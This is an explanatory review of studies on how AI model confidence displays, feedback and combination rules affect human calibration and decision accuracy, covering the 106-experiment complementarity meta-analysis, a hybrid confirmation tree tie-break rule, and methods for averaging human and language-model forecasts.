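A calibrated model that is right 94% of the time has to give probabilities close to 0% or 100% for most cells. A perfect model would display 0% or 100% every time, which is the same as showing the right answer. The novices had already seen 100 right answers, and their probability estimates were still far too extreme.

Someone who is right 70% of the time would score worse by copying that certainty than by assigning 70% to their preferred answer. The cautious display understated the model's accuracy, but its certainty was closer to what a novice could justify.

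Simple imitation doesn't explain all the results, though. Nearly half of the novices' answers were at most 10% or at least 90%, and the recalibrated display was more extreme still. If the novices had copied it, their answers should have become more extreme, but their slope did not change. Perhaps people reasoned that they should be uncertain when such an accurate model gave uncertain forecasts, but that its confident forecasts were little evidence of their own ability. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from imitation that works mainly in one direction.

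### Confidence that drifts towards a model's

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that people's confidence can also rise. They asked 270 people to judge from eight facts, such as age and occupation, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered 40 questions alone, 40 with a model and then 40 alone again. The model was right on 80% of its questions and its average confidence was 80.4%, so it was well calibrated. People's own answers were right about 64% of the time in all three stages.

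While people worked with the model, their average confidence in their own answers moved closer to the model's. After the model was removed, their confidence moved part of the way back but stayed closer to the model's than at the start. The model's role made no detectable difference to this shift, which occurred even when the model made all the decisions and people only watched.

For most participants, this move towards the model's confidence was in the wrong direction. During the stage with the model, 201 of 270 were overconfident but less confident than the model. If someone who is right 64% of the time goes from 74% to 77% confidence, their overconfidence grows from 10 points to 13. Only 25 people were both overconfident and more confident than the model, so moving towards it would improve their calibration.

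The evidence that people's confidence moved toward the model's is stronger than the evidence that this harmed their calibration. Li and colleagues report that among the 201 people, those whose confidence was closest to the model's were the worst calibrated. But this is largely arithmetic, because someone who is right 64% of the time is worse calibrated when 79% confident than when 70% confident. A more informative sign of harm is that more accurate people were slightly more confident at the start (a correlation of 0.17) but not in the later stages. The study also had no group that worked alone throughout, so practice may have caused some of the rise in confidence.

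Half of the participants learned after each question whether they had been right. Their confidence drifted less toward the model's than that of the other participants, and by the final stage it was no longer clearly closer to the model's than at the start. Li and colleagues suggested pairing overconfident users with less confident models, and the results with the cautious cell classifier support this.

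### Helping with a decision and teaching a person

Exaggerating the confidence of displayed advice may help people make better immediate decisions. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) gave people advice on four tasks, such as dating paintings and spotting sarcasm. The advice was the average answer of earlier participants, not a model's output, and was roughly calibrated. Some people saw it unchanged, and others saw a version with exaggerated confidence. Exaggeration made people's final answers more accurate. When two of the tasks were repeated with British participants, it raised accuracy by 5.2 points on average.

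This is probably because people give advice too little weight, and exaggerating the advice compensates for that. Suppose the calibrated forecast is 90%, and people move 37% of the way from their first estimate to the forecast they see.

| First estimate | Final estimate if the display says 70% | If it says 90% | If it says 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 42% | 49% | 52% |
| 35% | 48% | 55% | 58% |

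The exaggerated figure moves both people past 50%, while the cautious one leaves both on the wrong side of 50% nine times out of ten. Exaggeration also sways people when the advice is wrong, so it is safest when the advice is very accurate. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that it can mislead users and say their method is not yet suitable for practical use.

These results suggest that displaying more extreme probabilities to improve people's immediate decisions may conflict with helping them build skill, which favours more cautious ones. But the results come from different tasks, and neither experiment tested a display for both purposes. The novices judged each cell before seeing the prediction and never revised their answer, so their experiment doesn't show how much a cautious display would have harmed their decisions.

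That drawback may shrink with experience. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge from a model's stated confidence whether its answer was right, and told them after each trial whether it was. People shown an underconfident model judged correctly 62% of the time in the first ten trials and 88% in the last ten of 50. People shown a better-calibrated model improved from 62% to 86%. The signal was unusually clear, since an ideal observer would have judged correctly 97% of the time. Still, the result suggests that people can learn to read an underconfident model's 70% as a strong prediction. If they do, they may also stop learning caution from the display. The novices could not learn this way because they never saw the right answers alongside the model's predictions.

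Another option is to adjust the model's displayed probabilities to fit the user's own confidence. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*, tested this in a card game with 703 people. The adjustment raised the share of good final guesses by only about 2 percentage points.

*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical example of the conflict. An algorithm decides which of three tests a doctor will use. The tests' true weights in predicting a disease are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the doctor believes they are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. Each test the doctor uses adds the square of the doctor's mistake about its weight to the expected squared error, and each unused test adds the square of its true weight.

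For a single patient, the algorithm should leave out the most informative test, because the doctor's weight for it is so far off. The error is then 0.3² + 0.05² = 0.0925, compared with 0.5² + 0.05² = 0.2525 with all three tests. If the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once, the error with all three tests falls to zero from the second patient onwards. Without the most informative test, it stays at 0.09 for every later patient. After three patients, the total error is lower with all three tests (0.2525) than without the most informative one (0.2725).

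Real people learn less reliably. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that chose what kind of help to give on each question. In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, the version designed for immediate accuracy worked consistently. The version designed for learning taught people more than the accuracy version did only in the first experiment, and only if they didn't much enjoy demanding thought.

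How much people learn also depends on the form of help. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), people who made a choice about nutrition and then saw a recommendation with an explanation made better decisions but learned nothing, while those who saw only the explanation and had to decide for themselves did learn. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that people who lost access to AI while solving arithmetic and reading problems did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it.

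### Errors that outlast the model, and the limits of the evidence

People can also learn to repeat a model's mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), people did a simulated medical classification task with help from a biased model, and they kept making the same errors after the help ended. A follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), found that a warning reduced this effect, but people who had used the model still made more errors than those who had worked without it.

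These people had learned something about particular cases, which the novices looking at blood cells apparently had not. This may be because the tissue samples followed a simple rule about which of two colours was more common, while cancerous cells differ from healthy ones in many ways. Novices might need far more practice, or teaching that responds to their own mistakes, to learn which cells are hard to judge.

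The researchers found this improvement in calibration with one task and one model, and they tested novices straight after practice, in a session that typically lasted 48 minutes. The improvement may not last a week or carry over to other kinds of judgement. A cautious display could also make a well-calibrated expert underconfident. Language models might have a similar effect on people who forecast world events, since the models' forecasts tend to be too close to 50%, but the experiment with blood cells is only a reason to test this.

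The experiment also raises a problem of honesty. Participants knew that the model was 94% accurate, but the researchers didn't tell them that its probabilities were too cautious. The researchers argue that a model's calibrated probability should stay available to users, and that anyone who alters it for teaching should say so. Their experiment doesn't show whether people would still learn caution from a display they knew was toned down.

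## Whether the person and the model together beat the better of the two

Most of the studies above compare people who have a model with people who don't. But an organisation that already has a model can also use it alone, so it needs to know whether the person and the model together are more accurate than the better of the two alone, which is called complementarity. On average they are not, at least when the person sees the model's answer and then makes the final decision.

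### The average of 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, collected 74 papers from January 2020 to June 2023 that reported how well people alone, the AI alone, and the two together performed. The papers included 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. To compare tasks as different as diagnosis and writing, the researchers expressed each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation.

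| Comparison | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI clearly helped people, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The estimate of how much AI helped may be somewhat too high, because there were signs that journals had favoured studies in which it helped. There were no signs of similar bias in the comparison with the better of the two.

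The second comparison is demanding because it assumes that somebody knows beforehand whether the person or the AI is better. The last two rows show why this is useful to know. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

People had the final say in more than 95% of these systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. Their example is an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which people spotted fake hotel reviews or classified pictures of birds. The last three rows of the next table are a rough calculation from the published figures. It assumes that the person's and the AI's errors are unrelated, and that people keep any answer on which they and the AI agree.

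| | Hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 55% | 81% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| Person with AI | 69% | 90% |
| Cases on which they would disagree | 48% | 36% |
| Disagreements that people settled correctly | 60% | 86% |
| Disagreements settled correctly by always following the better of the two | 69% | 61% |

When people disagreed with the AI about the birds, they chose the right answer far more often than they would have by always trusting themselves, so they must often have recognised when the AI was right. With the hotel reviews, they would have done better by always following the AI.

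When people make numerical estimates, they usually give advice too little weight. This could produce the same pattern even if they had no skill at judging the AI, because under-weighting advice does little harm when the person is more accurate than the AI.

The type of task also mattered. The average effect was −0.27 for decisions among fixed options and +0.19 for creative work such as writing, although the estimate for creative work comes from only 34 effect sizes and the true effect could be zero. Giving a probability is closer to making a decision than to creative work. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no detectable difference, and neither did the type of participant.

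The results varied so widely that the average is a poor guide to how any particular team will perform. In a later study, teams assessed the reproducibility of quantitative social science, and those assisted by AI outperformed those led by AI but did not outperform those without it (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026, *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*).

### Whether people had a chance to learn

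Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), a team led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, think this verdict is too pessimistic. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, they reviewed the same 74 papers and recorded what chance each experiment gave people to learn. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which people found out the right answers.

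The researchers then compared effects between conditions with and without this feedback. All figures in the table are relative to the person or the model alone, whichever did better.

| Conditions | Effect sizes | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
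| Explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Both averages with feedback are positive, but both intervals include zero, so the reanalysis doesn't establish that people with feedback beat the better of the two. The evidence that feedback goes with better results is stronger among experiments with explanations, where the estimated difference was 0.60, with a 97% probability of being above zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. This is plausibly because explanations show people what the AI relied on, and they can then use the right answers to learn when that leads to good forecasts.

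None of the 74 papers compared feedback with no feedback in the same experiment, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways. The most encouraging figure also comes from only 24 effect sizes in at most ten papers. The direction of the results stayed the same when Berger and colleagues controlled, one at a time, for the other factors Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, which makes some alternative explanations less likely. The reanalysis may also understate what people can learn, because most studies reported only an average over the whole session, including the early cases. In three studies with data on each case, people agreed more with the better-performing AI over time, provided they had informative signals to learn from.

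In the experiments of Dietvorst and colleagues, people who abandoned a model after seeing its mistakes had to decide once, for all the remaining cases, whether to use it. Someone who decides case by case can use the same mistakes to learn which of the model's answers to accept.

Feedback also has to be prompt and accurate to teach much, and people who forecast world events may wait months for it. According to the institute's press release, *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), how the findings apply to language models is an open question.

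### Letting a second person break the tie

Organisations can also have the person and the model answer separately and combine their answers with a fixed rule, so that nobody has to judge the model's advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested one such rule, which they call the hybrid confirmation tree. If the person and the model agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the model's answer decides.

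The researchers used ten existing datasets with 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin lesions, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The researchers calculated what the rule would have decided for every possible pair of people who had answered without AI, rather than having real teams apply it. They then compared the rule's accuracy with that of people who had received the AI's advice.

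The rule was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (margin of error 3.7 to 5.3). The gain came from the cases where the first person and the model disagreed.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases | 21% | 13% |
| Advised people who ended up right | 34% | 80% |
| Tie-breakers who were right | 71% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly kept their own answer, whether or not the model was right. When the model disagreed with them and was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time, while the tie-breakers, who had no earlier answer to defend, sided with it 71% of the time. When the model was wrong, advised people sided with it 20% of the time and tie-breakers 53%.

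The rule does better because the model was usually right. It gains 37 points on 21% of cases, adding about 7.8 points to overall accuracy, and loses 33 points on 13% of cases, subtracting about 4.3. These rounded averages imply a net gain of 3.5 points, fairly close to the pooled estimate. The averages are approximate, partly because in four of the datasets different people answered with and without advice, so the researchers had to infer how many had changed their minds.

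Going by these datasets, a hospital that adopted the rule would need a second person for 20% to 49% of cases. It would also accept more of the model's mistakes, which could matter more than average accuracy if those mistakes are dangerous. The rule uses more human labour than advice does, so the comparison is not quite even, and some of the gain may come from having a second person's judgement.

The result depends heavily on how accurate the tie-breaker is. When the first person was in the least accurate third, the rule beat advice by 17 points if the tie-breaker came from the most accurate third, but did 1 point worse than advice if the tie-breaker came from the least accurate third. Berger and colleagues therefore suggest saving the most skilled people for the disagreements.

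Four of the datasets also included conditions in which the AI explained its answers. The rule did better than explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equally well in two, and worse in three. All three worse results came from a study of fake hotel reviews, in which the model was right 87% of the time. People alone, who act as tie-breakers under the rule, were right 51% of the time, little better than chance.

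### When the rule beats the model

Beating advice is not the same as beating the model. Let h be the probability that a person is right, and m the probability that the model is. If everyone's errors are unrelated, the rule is right with probability

hm + h²(1 − m) + (1 − h)mh

In the first term, the first person and the model are both right. In the second, the model is wrong but the first person and the tie-breaker are right, and in the third, the first person is wrong but the model and the tie-breaker are right. The next table applies the formula to people who are right 70% of the time. For comparison, it also shows how often they would be right if they accepted opposing advice 34% of the time when it was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong.

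| Model alone | Person with advice | Tie-break rule |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 71% | 74% |
| 77% | 75% | 81% |
| 90% | 78% | 87% |

The rule beats both the person and the model in the first two rows, but not in the third. It overrules the model only when two people separately contradict it, so it improves on the model only if two people who agree are right more often than the model is. On a yes-or-no question, two people who are each right 70% of the time are right 84% of the time when they agree, if their errors are unrelated. If the model is right more often than that, overruling it makes the forecasts less accurate.

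Real people tend to make the same mistakes, which makes their agreement less informative. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested the rule on six datasets. In five of them, people's answers resembled each other's more than they resembled the model's. The model alone was more accurate than the rule in all six.

Two of the datasets were about geopolitics. One had 52 questions from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, with forecasts by a statistical model. The other had 422 questions from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, with forecasts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leading language model there in early 2025. The rule was more accurate than a majority vote of three people, by 10.4 points on the competition's questions and 4.5 points on the benchmark's. It also needed 28% fewer human judgements than the vote on the competition's questions.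 This is an improvement for an organisation that must have a person approve every decision, even though the model alone would have been more accurate than the rule.

But these tests are of limited use to forecasters. The researchers turned every probability above 50% into a yes and every one below 50% into a no, so a forecast of 51% counted the same as one of 99%. The rule also outputs only a yes or no, which can't be calibrated and doesn't help someone who needs to know whether a risk is 5% or 30%.

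### Averaging probabilities

Probabilities can be combined without reducing them to a yes or no, most simply by averaging them. Averaging can work better than letting one forecaster revise after seeing the other's number. In *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median forecast of a human crowd and let them revise their own forecasts. The models' accuracy improved by 17 to 28%, but a plain average of the human and machine forecasts was more accurate than the revised forecasts. The models did not make full use of the human forecast, just as people do not make full use of advice.

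In the same paper, the combined forecast of 12 language models did not differ significantly in accuracy from that of 925 people on 31 questions. Giving the crowd and the models of that time equal weight was therefore reasonable, though 31 questions are too few to detect a modest difference.

Averaging works because of a simple property of the Brier score:

score of the average = average of the two scores − (average squared gap between the forecasts) / 4

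The average of the two forecasts never scores worse than the midpoint of their scores, and it beats that midpoint by more when the forecasts differ more. Suppose a person has a Brier score of 0.18 and a model 0.16. If their forecasts typically differ by 30 percentage points, the average scores 0.17 − 0.09/4 = 0.148, which is better than both. If they typically differ by only 10 points, it scores 0.168, which is worse than the model alone. The average beats the better forecaster only if the average squared gap between the forecasts is more than twice the difference between their scores.

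### When a weaker forecast still helps

A forecast too weak to deserve equal weight can still be useful. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) studied this in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, using 4,974 yes-or-no questions that already had a forecast from a prediction market, a human crowd or a statistical model. They asked four small or mid-sized open models for probabilities, without giving them internet search or the existing forecast.

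| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Existing forecast, recalibrated | 0.0757 |
| Best language model alone | 0.0946 |
| Existing forecast and language models combined | 0.0732 |

The best language model's score was 25% worse than the existing forecast's, yet adding the four models' forecasts improved the existing forecast by 3.35% (margin of error 1.8 to 4.9%). The weights used to combine the forecasts differed by source and were based on questions whose outcomes were already known when each forecast was made. More elaborate ways of combining the forecasts were not statistically detectably better.

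To see how a worse forecast can help, let e be the existing forecast minus the outcome, and d the model's forecast minus the existing one. If the combined forecast moves a share w of the way towards the model's, the ideal weight and the resulting improvement in the Brier score are

w = −average(de) / average(d²)

improvement = (average(de))² / average(d²)

Whether the model helps depends on the average of de, which is negative if the model tends to disagree in the direction of the truth, so that it is usually lower when the existing forecast is too high and higher when it is too low. Suppose the model typically differs from a market by 20 percentage points, so that d² averages 0.04, and de averages −0.008. The ideal weight on the model is then 0.2. Replacing the market's forecast with the model's would worsen the Brier score by 0.024, while moving a fifth of the way towards the model's would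 improve it by 0.0016. If de averaged zero, the model would not help at any weight, however much it disagreed with the market.

Combining two forecasts, whether by formula or by a person weighing advice, can help only if each side has information the other lacks and the method of combining them can use it. Either condition can fail on its own. A model that repeats the market price adds no information. The two people who each saw one of two coin tosses had all the information between them, but averaging their 50% forecasts could not reveal whether the tosses matched.

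The language models added most where few people had already forecast. When Tiwari and colleagues sorted the market and crowd questions by number of participants or trading volume, the models' combined weight averaged 0.20 in the least active quarter and 0.03 in the most active. The gain on Polymarket, where trading is heavy, was too small to distinguish from zero. Large crowds may already have used most of the information in a language model's forecast, although busy markets may also differ from quiet ones in other ways.

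When the researchers showed the language models the existing forecast before they made their own, the maximum gain from combining the two fell from 0.00153 to 0.00072. A model that has seen a market forecast of 70% tends to give a number that partly reflects it, which leaves less independent information for a formula to combine. The same could happen with a person who looks at a model's forecast before writing down their own.

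The size of the benefit is uncertain. On a later set of 1,173 questions the gain was similar, at 0.0023, but the margin of error included zero. The models also made their forecasts after the events. The researchers used only questions dated at least a month after each model's stated knowledge cutoff, but they could not rule out that some outcomes had leaked into the training data. A leading system that searches the news would be more accurate than these four models. It might deserve more weight than they did, or hardly any if it mostly finds what the market's traders have already read.
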